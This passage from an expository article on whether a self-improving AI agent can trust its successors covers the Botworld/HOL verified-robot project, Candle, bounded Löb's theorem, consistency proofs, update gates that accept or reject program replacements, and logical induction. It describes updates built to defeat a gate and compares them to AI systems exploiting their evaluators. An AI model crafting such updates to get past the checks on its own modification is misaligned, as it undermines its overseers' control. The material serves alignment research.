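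| Candle | Checking proofs inside the robot | In progress |
| Model-polymorphism library | Allowing each version to trust the next | In progress |
| Botworld in HOL | Defining what the robots can do | Finished |
| Suggester-verifier design | Controlling the robot | Finished |
| Correctness proof for the design | Showing that the robot does no worse than its default | Partial |
| A robot that rewrites itself with a proof | The goal of the project | Not built |

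The researchers concluded that the self-improving robot looked possible but would take more work than they had expected. They estimated that it would take 4 more person-years, on top of the more than 25 that had already gone into the prerequisites. A grant of $36,750 could pay for only a small part of that. The remaining work would have taken as much effort as the whole Milawa project, whose designers did not have to model a world for their proof checker to act in. The Botworld estimate comes from people who knew the tools well, but it is still a forecast, and they had already underestimated the work once.

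One obstacle was the first line of the robot's code, which runs the suggester. To run a program received as data, a robot needs a special command, usually called eval. In 2017, researchers were still working on the semantics of such a command and a verified implementation of it. Kumar and Fallenstein instead spliced the suggester's code into the robot's program before it ran. This is enough for a robot with one fixed suggester, but less convenient for one that improves its suggester, since every change produces a new combined program.

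The other obstacle was speed. The 2015 library has to process every definition a sentence depends on, and its running time grows faster than the number of definitions. That may be tolerable for a toy sentence about successors, but a Botworld proof needs definitions for a whole world and a theory of trust. Kumar and Fallenstein began an alternative library that treats as many definitions as possible as axioms instead of reconstructing them. They also automated some of the work of quoting statements from one level at another.

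Smaller problems had also slowed the project. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews*, reports that progress was slow because HOL had rough edges and needed further development. Kumar, a major contributor to HOL, was well placed to do this work. Meanwhile, an intern at MIRI was trying similar ideas in dependent type theory, a different kind of logic.

### What became of the code and of Candle

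Kumar and Fallenstein put their code on GitHub as Botworld.HOL. There seems to be no published account of a finished robot, but Kumar and others later completed two of the tools it lacked.

Sewell, Myreen, Kumar and colleagues added a verified Eval command to CakeML (*Cakes That Bake Cakes*, 2023). When a program calls Eval on new code, a copy of the compiler inside the program translates it into machine code, places the result in memory after the existing code, and runs it. New and old code can call each other's functions.

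Compiling the new code was fairly straightforward, but proving the result correct was not. CakeML's compiler has more than 30 passes, and its correctness proof follows a program through a series of intermediate languages. In each language, the proof now had to give a meaning to a block of machine code that appears while the program runs. Sewell and colleagues solved this with an oracle, an imaginary list of all the programs that Eval will receive, in order. The proof takes the next program from the list, checks that the machine code is what the compiler would produce from it, and gives the code that program's meaning. The oracle exists only in the proof, so the running program doesn't have to predict anything.

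The main reason for adding Eval was to build Candle, not Botworld. Candle's kernel has a special data type for theorems, and only the kernel can create data of this type. Users can write any code they like to search for proofs, and can add more while Candle is running, but that code can make theorems only through the kernel's rules. This resembles the division between suggester and verifier.

Candle is a clone of HOL Light, a well-known theorem prover. Its developers first described the finished prover in 2022, and *Candle* (Abrahamsson, Myreen and Kumar, 2025) gives an extended account. According to CakeML's *The Candle Interactive Theorem Prover*, Candle's correctness theorem covers the machine code that runs, and guarantees that every fact the program exports as a theorem is valid in higher-order logic. The developers carried out the verification in HOL4, so Candle has not verified itself,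 although the 2017 slides describe it as a self-verifying prover. Candle could presumably check a translation of the same soundness proof, but it would need an extra assumption to conclude from that proof that its own logic is consistent, just as outer HOL does.

Anyone who resumed the Botworld project could therefore start with a finished proof checker and a verified way to run the suggester. But Eval works only on Linux computers with x64 processors, and it never frees the memory that new code occupies, which could matter for a long-running robot. Sewell and colleagues also did not verify the operations that make new code safe to execute, such as clearing the processor's instruction cache where necessary. More importantly, neither tool supplies the missing parts of the robot's correctness proof or removes the need for a faster reflection library.

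### What outside reviewers thought of the 2015 paper

In 2016 the grant-maker Open Philanthropy was deciding how much to give MIRI, and asked MIRI for its most noteworthy recent results. MIRI sent five, including the paper on reflection in HOL4. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers, including Paul Christiano and Jacob Steinhardt, and assigned the paper to two of them. It found only one outside reviewer, because few people had the right background. It published the reviews without the reviewers' names.

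Open Philanthropy judged the reviewed work as a whole nontrivial but unimpressive, with this paper a notable exception. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, after considering a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the reviews were generally negative, mainly because reviewers did not think the results in two papers on logical uncertainty were important.

The outside reviewer's report on the HOL4 paper, in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), is much more favorable. To the reviewer's knowledge, the paper's system was the first to support a tower of reflective reasoning of any chosen depth in a general-purpose machine-checked logic. The reviewer guessed that about 20 people in the world could start such a project immediately, and that someone with their skills could complete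 the implementation in well under a year.

The reviewer also pointed out that the paper did not apply its principle to an actual self-updating program, and warned that the approach might fail at a larger scale in ways that were hard to predict. A few months later, Kumar and Fallenstein described one such problem, the slowness of the reflection library. Another criticism was that HOL still seemed to lack an executable proof checker for its inner copy. Kumar and colleagues had in fact already verified a kernel that carries out inference steps, but the 2015 paper did not connect it to the reflection principle. A program that receives proofs from elsewhere would need that connection.

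The two advisers had more doubts about the problem than about the solution. One considered the operating system a good test case and the paper a meaningful step forward, but expected the obstacle to disappear for reasoners that use probabilities and judge their own reliability from the kinds of evidence people use. This adviser thought the reliability of practical AI systems would probably remain an empirical question. The other called the paper the most impressive MIRI work they knew of but found it unexciting as safety research, because real agents would probably rely on heuristics and use logic only when it helped.

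The second adviser also suggested easier solutions for an AI that did depend on proofs. Its designers could add enough reflection axioms for any finite number of generations, or let it improve separate modules as long as each module kept some fairly weak properties. Soares replied that MIRI had tried a modular approach and quickly found that it did not help. He accepted that a finite chain helps in a sense, but thought it did not solve the underlying problem, which was that the best available models of abstract reasoning could not handle self-reference. In his view, a heuristic that approximates a failing method will probably fail too.

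This reply gives a reason to study the problem, but it doesn't show that an engineer would need model polymorphism. Milawa's modular upgrades work, but only because its designers could state exactly what a new checker had to preserve. For a system with a known maximum number of updates, a finite chain might also be enough. Soares hoped to encourage program verification researchers to develop tools for systems that change themselves, and was not trying to build practical AI out of theorem provers.

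Soares largely agreed with the first adviser's main point, expecting that principled reasoning with probabilities would avoid the obstacle. He observed that people manage to trust themselves most of the time. MIRI was then preparing its paper on logical induction, which was meant to turn that intuition into mathematics. Kumar and Fallenstein's plans for future work include a new version of the suggester-verifier design that could use logical induction and other reasoning that does not depend on proofs.

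## What limits on proof length and computing time change

The arguments so far put no limit on the length of the proofs that A and B may use. A real verifier has limited memory and time, so it can read proofs only up to a certain length. Such a limit removes only part of the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem, which is about proofs of any length. For any fixed length, A can prove that B's proofs up to that length are reliable, though the work required grows with the length. A still cannot prove the general statement, which covers every length at once.

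### Proofs with at most n symbols

Let □ₙφ now mean that T has a proof of φ with at most n symbols, so the subscript no longer refers to a theory. Only finitely many strings are that short, so a computer with enough time can check them all and determine whether □ₙφ holds, whereas a search with no limit on proof length might never end.

For this reason, T proves every instance of

□ₙφ → φ

in which n is a particular number and φ a particular sentence. If φ has a proof with at most n symbols, T proves φ and hence the implication. If it has none, T can confirm this by going through all the strings, and the implication holds because its condition is false. This works even when φ is "destroying the beacon is safe". Without the length limit, T could prove such an instance only if it could already prove φ.

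Critch gave a similar reason for optimism in a blog post, *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 3*. It concerns a program that looks for a proof, of at most 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, that a copy of itself will cooperate with it, and cooperates if it finds one. The program can show that it will cooperate if a short proof exists. Löb's theorem does not apply, because it requires showing that the program will cooperate if a proof of any length exists. But in *The Problem of IndignationBot, Part 4*, Critch reported a version of the theorem that does apply, and concluded that infinite resources did not cause the strange behaviour of such agents.

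### Löb's theorem with a length limit

Critch's theorem, from *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, concerns a family of sentences φ[k], one for each length limit k. For example, φ[k] might be "destroying the beacon in hour k is safe". Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, give a convenient form. Suppose that T proves the single sentence

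for every k > k₁, □ₖφ[k] → φ[k]

Then there is a number k₂ such that, for every k > k₂, T has a proof of φ[k] with at most k symbols.

So if T could prove that safety proofs within the limit are right, whatever the limit is, then for every late enough hour T would have a proof that destroying the beacon is safe, and that proof would be short enough for a verifier with that limit to accept. T can prove each instance separately, but it cannot prove the general statement without also proving these absurd conclusions.

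The proof follows the twelve-line derivation of Löb's theorem and keeps track of lengths. It uses a second, much smaller limit m, which we can take to be (log₂ k)². The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L[k] for which T proves

L[k] ↔ (□ₘL[k] → φ[k])

T can then reason as follows about any large k.

1. Suppose □ₘL[k]. Unpacking the definition of L[k] turns the proof of L[k] into a slightly longer proof of □ₘL[k] → φ[k].
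2. T also has a proof of □ₘL[k] itself, which consists of a written-out check of the proof of L[k]. The check is longer than the proof, but only by a predictable amount.
3. Together, these two proofs give a proof of φ[k]. Since m is tiny compared with k, the result has fewer than k symbols, so □ₖφ[k].
4. φ[k]. This follows from line 3 and the sentence that T proves by supposition.
5. So if □ₘL[k], then φ[k]. This is what L[k] asserts, so L[k] holds.
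6. Lines 1 to 5 are one fixed argument for every large k. Inserting the digits of a particular k gives a proof of L[k] with fewer than m symbols. So □ₘL[k].
7. φ[k]. This follows from lines 5 and 6.

The proof of φ[k] is again a fixed argument with the digits of k inserted, so for large k it fits within k symbols.

Line 2 takes the most work to make rigorous. Earlier papers by Critch and others assumed that the check is at most a fixed number of times longer than the proof. Duclaux and colleagues proved a weaker bound, a polynomial of degree 16, for a specific version of Peano arithmetic (PA), and showed that it is enough. They checked the whole theorem in Lean, where the proof of this bound took 96,000 lines.

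The theorem leaves open how large k has to be. If the check in line 2 had exactly m¹⁶ symbols, for example, its length would be (log₂ k)³², which stays below k only once k exceeds 2²⁵⁶, or about 10⁷⁷. No physical verifier could read a proof that long. A sharper bound might lower the number a lot, but nobody seems to know how far. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) lists the exact overhead as an open problem and says that a polynomial bound with explicit constants would show how much proof length the argument requires, not just that some length is enough. So the theorem rules out a general proof of self-trust for agents with length limits, but it doesn't show that an agent with a realistic limit would ever come across one of the absurd proofs.

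### What it costs to rule out a contradiction

Con(n) is the sentence "T has no proof of 0 = 1 with at most n symbols", which logicians call a finite consistency statement. If T is consistent, it proves Con(n) for each particular n, because a finite search confirms it. But writing out the search is hopeless even for n = 100, since an alphabet of 30 symbols gives more than 10¹⁴⁷ strings of that length.

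The logician Pavel Pudlák found much shorter proofs of Con(n), whose length grows only polynomially with n for a wide class of theories, according to Freund and Pakhomov's *Short Proofs for Slow Consistency* (2017). *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Nondeterministic Complexity and Related Classes* (2026) explains that the method relies on a partial definition of truth. No formula of arithmetic defines truth for all arithmetical sentences, but T can define it for sentences up to a fixed complexity. A proof with n symbols contains no formula longer than n symbols, so one such definition covers every formula in it. T can then prove that the axioms are true and that the rules preserve truth, so every line of the proof is true and the last line cannot be 0 = 1.

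Harvey Friedman showed in unpublished work that, for some fixed ε greater than 0, every proof of Con(n) in T has at least about n^ε symbols. Even if ε is small, this bound eventually exceeds any multiple of log n. *Incompleteness in the finite domain* (2016) uses it to derive Gödel's second theorem indirectly. Suppose that T proved the general statement "for every n, Con(n)". A proof of Con(n) for a particular n would then need only that one proof and the digits of n, of which there are 20 in binary when n is a million. The length of the proofs would grow like log n, which contradicts Friedman's bound.

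The gap between the two bounds is wide. Duclaux and colleagues needed to know whether T can prove Con(n) in about n symbols, and found that the question is still open.

### Trust that A can pay for in advance

The argument about truth gives A more than consistency. If every line of a short proof is true, then so is the last line, which may be S(a), "action a is safe for the beacon". So for any fixed n, a theory such as PA proves

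for every action a, □ₙS(a) → S(a)

This is line 5 of the argument from shared rules, restricted to proofs with at most n symbols. If B's verifier rejects anything longer, A can see this in B's code, and the rest of the argument still works. A can then prove that B will take only safe actions, without using new axioms or large cardinals and without predicting what B will do. A needs to prove this only once, before the handover, and the proof covers every decision B makes afterwards.

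Such trust requires long proofs. Duclaux and colleagues use a self-defeating program to show that proving a search will fail can take a longer proof than the one being searched for. A similar program gives a lower bound on the proof length needed for A. Let e be the action "look for a proof of S(e) with at most n symbols, destroy the beacon if you find one, and otherwise leave the beacon alone". If T's theorems about safety are true, there is no such proof, because its existence would make e unsafe. So e is safe, but every proof of this in T has more than n symbols.

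Suppose A has proved the trust statement for n. In particular, if □ₙS(e), then e is safe. But by the design of e, if □ₙS(e), then e is unsafe. So □ₙS(e) is false, and e leaves the beacon alone. Adding these few lines to A's proof of the trust statement gives a proof of S(e). Since every proof of S(e) has more than n symbols, the proof of the trust statement must have nearly n symbols or more.

This matters because A has a length limit too. With the known methods, the length of the proof A needs is a polynomial in n. If it were n², an agent that can read a trillion symbols could approve a successor limited to a million. That successor could approve one limited to a thousand, which could approve one limited to about thirty. Much as in the chain from T₁₀₀ to T₀, each successor is more restricted than the last, but here the theory stays the same and the permitted proofs get shorter. A could not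 even approve an exact copy of itself in this way. The designers could use a larger computer for the first handover, but this would not help B approve its own successor.

In one respect, length limits allow A more than before. T cannot prove that the stronger theory "T plus the axiom that T is consistent" is consistent. But if the stronger theory is consistent, T can prove for each n that it has no contradiction within n symbols. Freund and Pakhomov report Pudlák's conjecture that these proofs are longer than any polynomial in n. *The Consistency of Arithmetic* (2018) considers the related case of a sceptic who accepts only principles weaker than PA. If similar conjectures are right, any proof the sceptic accepts will rule out only contradictions much shorter than the proof itself. Such a proof may not convince the sceptic that looking for a contradiction is a waste of time.

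### Is it enough to prove every case?

T proves Con(n) for each n but not the general statement. The logician Sergei Artemov thinks the individual cases are enough. In *Provability of Consistency* (2026), he argues that PA can prove its own consistency in the sense that the mathematician David Hilbert intended, and that logicians have drawn too strong a conclusion from Gödel's theorem. The general statement also covers the extra "numbers" of nonstandard models, and one of these may behave like the code of a proof of 0 = 1, even though the code of a real proof is always an ordinary number. In Artemov's view, the general statement is therefore stronger than consistency.

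Artemov also wants a proof in PA that PA can prove every case. A selector proof of the sentences F(0), F(1), F(2) and so on consists of a program s and one ordinary proof in PA that, for every x, s(x) is a proof of F(x). Mathematicians often argue this way without using the term. For example, they show that the product of two polynomials is a polynomial by giving a formula for its coefficients. For any two particular polynomials, the formula gives a proof in arithmetic that their product has the stated form.

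For consistency, F(x) is "x is not the code of a proof of 0 = 1". Given x, Artemov's program decodes x into a list of formulas, chooses a partial definition of truth that covers them all, and writes out the argument that every line is true. PA proves that the program always succeeds.

Critics asked how much this achieves. In a 2019 mailing-list thread, *Notes on "Artemov Consistency"*, the philosopher Richard Kimberly Heck considered the claim that a theory proves, for each n, that n is not a proof of 0 = 1. A weak form of arithmetic proves this claim about every theory that contains basic arithmetic, including PA with 0 = 1 added as an axiom. This is because a consistent theory can prove each case by a finite check, and an inconsistent theory proves everything. Artemov answered that Heck had misunderstood the proposal. Heck (2019) replied that Artemov's argument was just an informal proof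 of the same weak claim.

Grobner (2026), in *Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem*, distinguishes two kinds of selector. The first kind, if given a real proof of 0 = 1, would use the contradiction to derive the sentence it was supposed to prove. The second kind finds the axioms that a given derivation uses and proves them consistent. Grobner extends the second kind to set theory, but sees it as a form of proof between checking single cases and proving the general statement, not as a challenge to Gödel's theorem.

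Artemov now accepts that ruling out the first kind takes an informal judgement about what counts as a proof of consistency. The usual approach needs such a judgement too, because PA can prove some contrived versions of the general statement. This is a fair reply about definitions, but selector proofs also have limits. Gadsby (2025) notes in *Properties of Selector Proofs* that PA has no selector proof of the consistency of PA plus "PA is consistent".

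Artemov concludes that there is no logical barrier to AI that verifies itself, but the selector proof does not give A what it needs for the beacon. A has to prove one sentence about every action B might take, before it knows which actions those will be. The selector proof establishes that, for every x, F(x) has a proof. To conclude that F(x) is true for every x, A would have to infer truth from provability for all x at once. *Non-Compact Proofs* (2025), also by Artemov, points out that this kind of step relies on □F → F, which PA cannot prove in general. Once B has found a particular proof, the program can produce a certificate for A to check. But A would then be using B as an adviser, which it could already do by checking the original proof.

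### Gates that must always answer

A proof about B covers one design. Moser and colleagues ask whether a single gate could check every possible update. Their gate V always accepts or rejects a proposed replacement q for a program p. Their score J is 1 for programs that output 1 on the input 0, and 0 for all others. Their first theorem is that no gate accepts exactly the updates that raise the score.

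To prove it, take a program p that outputs 0, so that J(p) = 0. For any gate V, there is a program q that does the following:

1. Run V on p and q.
2. If V accepts q, output 0.
3. If V rejects q, output 1.

The first step requires q to use its own code, and Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. Since V always stops, so does q. If V accepts q, then J(q) = 0 and V has accepted a program no better than p. If V rejects q, then J(q) = 1 and V has rejected an improvement.

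Moser and colleagues remark that this is close to a restatement of Rice's theorem. Rice showed that no program can decide, for every program, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. Once p is fixed, "scores higher than p" is a property of this kind. Their result therefore holds for any score that depends only on what programs do, as long as some program scores higher than another. Their proof goes further by constructing an update that defeats a given gate. They compare this update to AI systems that learn to exploit their evaluators.

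In their second theorem, Moser and colleagues show that a search program can fail even if it only has to find one improvement, not judge them all. The program receives p and the code of a generator that lists proposed updates. It must return an improvement from the list if there is one, and never return anything else. They construct a generator whose first proposal outputs 0 if the search program picks it and 1 otherwise. All the other proposals are copies of p. If the search program picks the first proposal, that proposal is no better than p. If it doesn't, the first proposal is an improvement, and the search program has either missed it or returned a copy of p.

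Random choices do not help either. Suppose a gate tosses coins, always stops, and gives the wrong answer with probability at most one third. An ordinary program could go through every possible sequence of tosses, compute the exact probability that the gate accepts, and accept if that probability is at least one half. That program would be a perfect gate, which is impossible. Hiding the gate's code makes it harder to construct the update that defeats it, but the update still exists. The theorems do not apply to a gate that consults a person, because such a gate is not a computable procedure.

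A finite search can settle whether T has a contradiction within n symbols, and A can cover longer proofs by using more computation. This limit is different, because no amount of computing makes V perfect when q can always wait for V's answer and do the opposite. The theorem does not make any particular improvement impossible to recognise. For any one pair of programs, some gate gives the right answer, if only because its designer wrote that answer in, but no single gate is right about every pair.

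A gate can still avoid all bad updates by accepting only updates that come with a proof in a sound theory. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate will miss infinitely many improvements. For example, p may score 0 because it runs forever, and the theory may be unable to prove that p runs forever. Steinhardt was willing to accept missing these improvements.

### Faster on the test, worse at the task

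The guarantees hold again if the steps, the proposals and the time for each proposal are all limited. In Moser and colleagues' third theorem, an answer counts towards the score only if it comes within a fixed number of steps. The generator makes a fixed number of proposals, with a fixed time to produce each one. A search program can then run every proposal and return the first with a higher bounded score. The self-defeating update no longer works, because running the whole search inside itself would exceed the time limit and give it a score of 0.

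But a higher bounded score need not mean a better program. Suppose a program's true score is the number of tasks, out of ten, that it eventually solves. The first version solves all ten, but too slowly for any to count, so its bounded score is 0 and its true score is 10. The next version solves one task quickly and eight slowly, and gets one wrong, so its scores are 1 and 9. Each later update speeds up one slow task and makes the program fail another. After five updates, the program solves five tasks quickly and fails the other five. A gate that makes no errors about the bounded score accepts all five updates, even though the true score falls from 10 to 5.

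Moser and colleagues prove this for any even number of tasks, in one of the two proofs they did not check in Lean. The chain involves no self-reference, and nobody is trying to fool the gate. Retesting with a longer time limit would reveal the loss, and they recommend doing so from time to time. They leave open how fast the loss could grow if the program that proposes updates adapts to the testing schedule.

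The example also shows why the argument needs B both to reach the same conclusions as A and to reach them faster. Each new version is faster on the tasks that count, but it gives a wrong answer to a task that the previous version solved. Amin's gate would reject the first update, because it requires a proof that the new program preserves every result of the old one, including those that took too long for the test to count.

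## Trust learned from a reasoner's record: logical induction

B's record of a thousand correct answers can make it probable that its next answer will be right, though it cannot prove it. To use the record, A must be able to assign probabilities to mathematical claims it has not settled, including claims about B's probabilities and its own. Using probability instead of proof also removes the contradiction that kept A from trusting its own theory.

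### Löb's theorem fails for probabilities

Let P(φ) be the probability that a reasoner gives to φ, and suppose the reasoner can also prove sentences about P. In place of "if T proves φ, then φ is true", consider

P(φ) ≥ 0.95 → φ

If Löb's theorem carried over, the reasoner could prove this only when it could prove φ anyway. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that the theorem does not carry over. Let φ be 0 = 1. The reasoner can prove each of these lines:

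1. 0 ≠ 1. This is a theorem of arithmetic.
2. P(0 ≠ 1) ≥ 0.99. Anything the reasoner has proved gets a probability as close to 1 as we like, and the reasoner can prove that too.
3. P(0 = 1) ≤ 0.01. The probabilities of a sentence and its negation add up to 1.
4. P(0 = 1) ≥ 0.95 → 0 = 1. The condition contradicts line 3, so the implication holds.

A consistent T cannot prove the matching sentence about provability. The two cases differ at line 3, because the reasoner knows that it never gives a high probability to both a sentence and its negation, but T cannot prove that it never proves both.

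The twelve-line derivation of Löb's theorem fails at line 7, the step from "L is provable" to "it is provable that L is provable". In Armstrong's version, L is the sentence "if P(L) ≥ 0.9, then φ". A reasoner whose probability for L is at least 0.9 is nearly certain only that this probability is at least 0.9 minus some error, which can be as small as we like but not zero. Because of this error, the derivation reaches φ only when P(L) is slightly above 0.9, say 0.9001. L requires φ to hold whenever P(L) is at least 0.9, so L does not follow and the proof stops.

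*Axioms for typefree subjective probability* (2022) shows, for a minimal set of axioms, that removing the error brings back a contradiction. Suppose that whenever P(φ) is exactly 1, the reasoner is certain that P(φ) is 1. Let λ be the sentence "the probability of λ is not 1". If P(λ) were 1, the reasoner would be certain of this, and therefore certain that λ is false. It cannot be certain of both λ and its negation, so P(λ) is not 1. But this proves λ, and whatever the reasoner proves has probability 1, so P(λ) is 1.

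The failure of Löb's theorem has a cost, because some programs, such as the ones Critch studied, use the theorem to cooperate with copies of themselves. *Probabilistic Payor Lemma?*, an online post, recovers part of what they lose. Say that the reasoner believes x if P(x) is above some fixed level, such as 0.9. The lemma states that if the reasoner can prove "if I believe that my believing x implies x, then x", it can prove x. The proof is short:

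1. If x, then believing x implies x. This is true of any x.
2. So if the reasoner believes x, it believes that believing x implies x. This is because a consequence of x is at least as probable as x.
3. So if the reasoner believes x, then x. This follows from line 2 and the supposition.
4. The reasoner believes line 3, because it has proved it.
5. x. This follows from line 4 and the supposition.

No line of the proof requires the reasoner to know its own probabilities exactly. The post does not settle whether a reasoner can consistently know that it obeys all the rules of probability that the proof and its intended uses require.

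### A probability assignment that describes itself

Armstrong's argument assumes that there is a suitable P. Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász showed that there is, in work that MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) made public. Yudkowsky's post *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* gives the two conditions that connect P with the reasoner's beliefs about P:

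- If a < P(φ) < b, the reasoner is certain that a < P(φ) < b.
- If the reasoner gives any positive probability to "a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b", then a ≤ P(φ) ≤ b.

The reasoner therefore knows its own probabilities to any number of decimal places, but not exactly. Yudkowsky's example is the sentence "you assign this statement a probability less than 30 per cent". A reasoner that knew its probability was exactly 30 per cent would know the sentence was false, and one that knew it was 29 per cent would know it was true. Under the two conditions, the probability is 30 per cent, and the reasoner is certain that it lies between 0.2999 and 0.30001 but cannot tell whether it is slightly above or below 30 per cent. The reasoner thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that it is below, which is the right probability for the sentence. In the discussion of the post, one of the researchers called this a modest limitation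 and compared it to programming, where nobody relies on two decimal numbers being exactly equal.

The existence proof uses a fixed-point theorem and gives no way to compute P. No program can compute P, because P gives probability 1 to every theorem of T and 0 to every sentence that T refutes. Suppose a program could calculate P to within a quarter. Then we could write a program r that uses it to estimate P("r outputs 0") and outputs 1 if the estimate is above one half, and 0 otherwise. Since r always stops, T can prove what r outputs. If r outputs 0, then "r outputs 0" is a theorem and has probability 1, so r should have output 1. If r outputs 1, then T refutes "r outputs 0" and the sentence has probability 0, so r should have output 0.

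A cannot base its decisions on probabilities that no program can compute. Christiano's system is also open to the procrastination paradox, described in an earlier section. A computable reasoner has to start with probabilities that are partly wrong and improve them over time.

### Sentences as bets

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that does this. It treats the probability of a sentence as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. If the share for "B's next action is safe" has a price of 70 cents on day n, the reasoner gives that sentence a probability of 70 per cent on that day. We write Pₙ(φ) for the price of the share for sentence φ on day n.

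A slow process generates theorems in the background. For example, by day n it might have produced every theorem of Peano arithmetic with a proof of at most n characters. The aim is for the prices to be right well before the proofs arrive.

Prices are good if no trader can make money from them. A trader is a program that takes the day's number, n, and produces a rule for buying and selling at that day's prices. It must produce the rule in time polynomial in n, so its running time can grow from day to day, but not exponentially. The amounts it trades must change continuously with the prices.

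A trader exploits the market if its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not. We value its shares on a given day under every assignment of true and false to sentences that is consistent with the theorems proved so far. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stayed at 50 cents forever. A trader could buy one share a day, risking a limited sum until the proof appeared, and gain 50 cents on every share it bought afterwards.

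A trader can also profit from sentences that T never settles. Suppose T proves "φ or ψ" but neither φ nor ψ separately. Ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents cost $5 together. At least one of the sentences is true, so the shares are worth at least $10.

A logical inductor is a sequence of market prices that satisfies the logical induction criterion, which is that no efficient trader exploits the market. The criterion is a weaker form of the requirement to avoid Dutch books, which are sets of bets that are sure to lose. A traditional argument for the laws of probability is that a reasoner who breaks them will accept a Dutch book. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, note that a bookmaker can construct one by knowing a single logical fact that the reasoner does not. Avoiding every Dutch book therefore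 requires logical omniscience, whereas a logical inductor has to withstand only bookmakers with limited time.

### How the algorithm sets prices

Suppose there is only one trader, which trades on only one sentence and orders 0.6 − p shares at price p. It buys if the price is 50 cents, sells if it is 70 cents, and does nothing at 60 cents. The algorithm therefore sets the price at 60 cents, and the trader makes no money.

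With many sentences, the algorithm looks for prices that stay the same under an adjustment that raises each sentence's price by the number of shares the trader would buy, lowers it by the number the trader would sell, and keeps every price between $0 and $1. Because the adjustment is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that such prices exist. At those prices the trader buys only at $1 and sells only at $0, so it cannot profit, whichever sentences turn out to be true. The algorithm tries sets of fractions as prices, one after another, until it finds a set close enough to limit the trader's profit on day n to 1/2ⁿ dollars. These limits add up to at most $1 over all time.

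This works only because traders respond continuously. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ today is below 50 cents". A trader that bought one share at any price below 50 cents and sold one at any other price would profit whatever the price was. A continuous trader that switches from buying to selling has to pass through a price at which it does neither. As a result, the prices of such sentences, one for each day, approach 50 cents, and no efficient trader can predict on which side of 50 cents they will fall.

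The algorithm combines all efficient traders into one. It works through a list of every pair of a program and a polynomial time limit, adding one pair each day. Each trader appears in versions with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and the algorithm scales down any trade that could lose more than the budget. It gives smaller weights to traders later in the list and to larger budgets, to limit their combined losses. If any single trader could exploit the market, the combined trader could too, but the algorithm chooses prices so that the combined trader never gains more than $1.

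### What an inductor learns from a record

Garrabrant and colleagues compare an inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who received many formulas without proofs from Srinivasa Ramanujan. After Hardy had verified enough of them, he had reason to believe new ones that he could not prove himself.

Suppose B names an action each day and claims that T proves it safe. If B can produce its nth claim in time polynomial in n and all the claims are theorems, the price of the nth claim on day n approaches $1, even if the proof does not appear until day 2ⁿ. If the price kept falling below 99 cents, a trader could buy a share, wait for the proof, make a profit of more than a cent, and repeat this forever.

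If T proves nine in ten of the claims and disproves the rest, and no efficient method can tell which are which, the price approaches 90 cents. In either case, the inductor does not need information about how B works. This is close to what the appeal to B's record was supposed to achieve.

A record can still mislead. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a sequence in which the first sentence depends on whether a certain distant digit of π is even, the next ten all depend on a second digit, the next hundred on a third, and so on. A reasoner that cannot calculate the digits should give every sentence a probability of 50 per cent. If the digit for a block of a billion sentences turns out to be even, all billion are true and the reasoner looks badly calibrated, although it did nothing wrong. Similarly, A may learn little from B's thousand right answers if they all depended on one fact. The inductor's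 average error on a series of claims does go to zero if it can find out whether each claim was true before judging the next.

Inductors also learn to rely on formal theories. If T is consistent, then for any computable function f, the probability an inductor gives on day n to "T has no contradiction within f(n) symbols" approaches 1 as n grows, however fast f grows. In the previous section, A needed proofs that grew longer with n to get this kind of assurance. An inductor that starts from Peano arithmetic can even learn to rely on the stronger theory ZFC in this way, if ZFC is consistent. Inductors also learn to give low probabilities to the consistency of inconsistent theories, often before anyone could find the contradiction, as long as an efficient program can list the theories. A program that assumed every theory was consistent until it saw a contradiction would do as well on consistent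 theories, but it would rely on inconsistent ones until their contradictions were found.

The unrestricted sentence "T is consistent" is different. T neither proves nor refutes it, so its price settles somewhere strictly between $0 and $1.

### The self-trust theorem

A reasoner that expects to know more later should now give each statement the probability it expects, on average, to give it later. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that inductors come to satisfy this condition, but meeting it is not enough for trust. Suppose A gives φ a probability of 50 per cent and expects to give it either 90 or 10 per cent next year, with equal chances. The average of these is 50 per cent, so A meets the condition. But φ might be true exactly when the later probability is 10 per cent, in which case A would do better to believe the opposite of what its later self believes.

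The self-trust theorem rules this out. Let φₙ be the sentence that the inductor considers on day n, and let q be the probability it will give φₙ on a later day, f(n). The theorem is

Eₙ(φₙ · C) ≳ pₙ · Eₙ(C)

The symbols have the following meanings:

- **φₙ** counts as 1 if the sentence is true and 0 if it is false. An efficient program must be able to write down the sequence of sentences.
- **f(n)** is the day to which the inductor defers. It must come after day n, and calculating the date must take time at most polynomial in f(n). It may be tomorrow or day 2ⁿ.
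- **pₙ** is the level of confidence in question, such as 0.95.
- **C** measures whether q is above pₙ, with a blurred threshold. It is 0 if q is at or below pₙ, rises steadily to 1 over a short distance, and stays at 1 after that. If pₙ is 0.95 and the distance is 0.01, then C is one half when q is 0.955.
- **Eₙ** is the inductor's expected value on day n, which it calculates from that day's prices.
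- **≳** means that any amount by which the left side falls short of the right side shrinks to zero as n grows.

Roughly, the inductor gives φ a probability of at least 95 per cent on the supposition that it will later give φ a probability above 95 per cent. This is a probabilistic counterpart of line 5 in the argument from shared rules, with "B has proved it" replaced by "I will be confident of it" and "it is true" replaced by "it is probably true". It also fits the Vingean principle, since the inductor need not know which sentences it will later be confident about.

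The theorem follows from a stronger result about averages:

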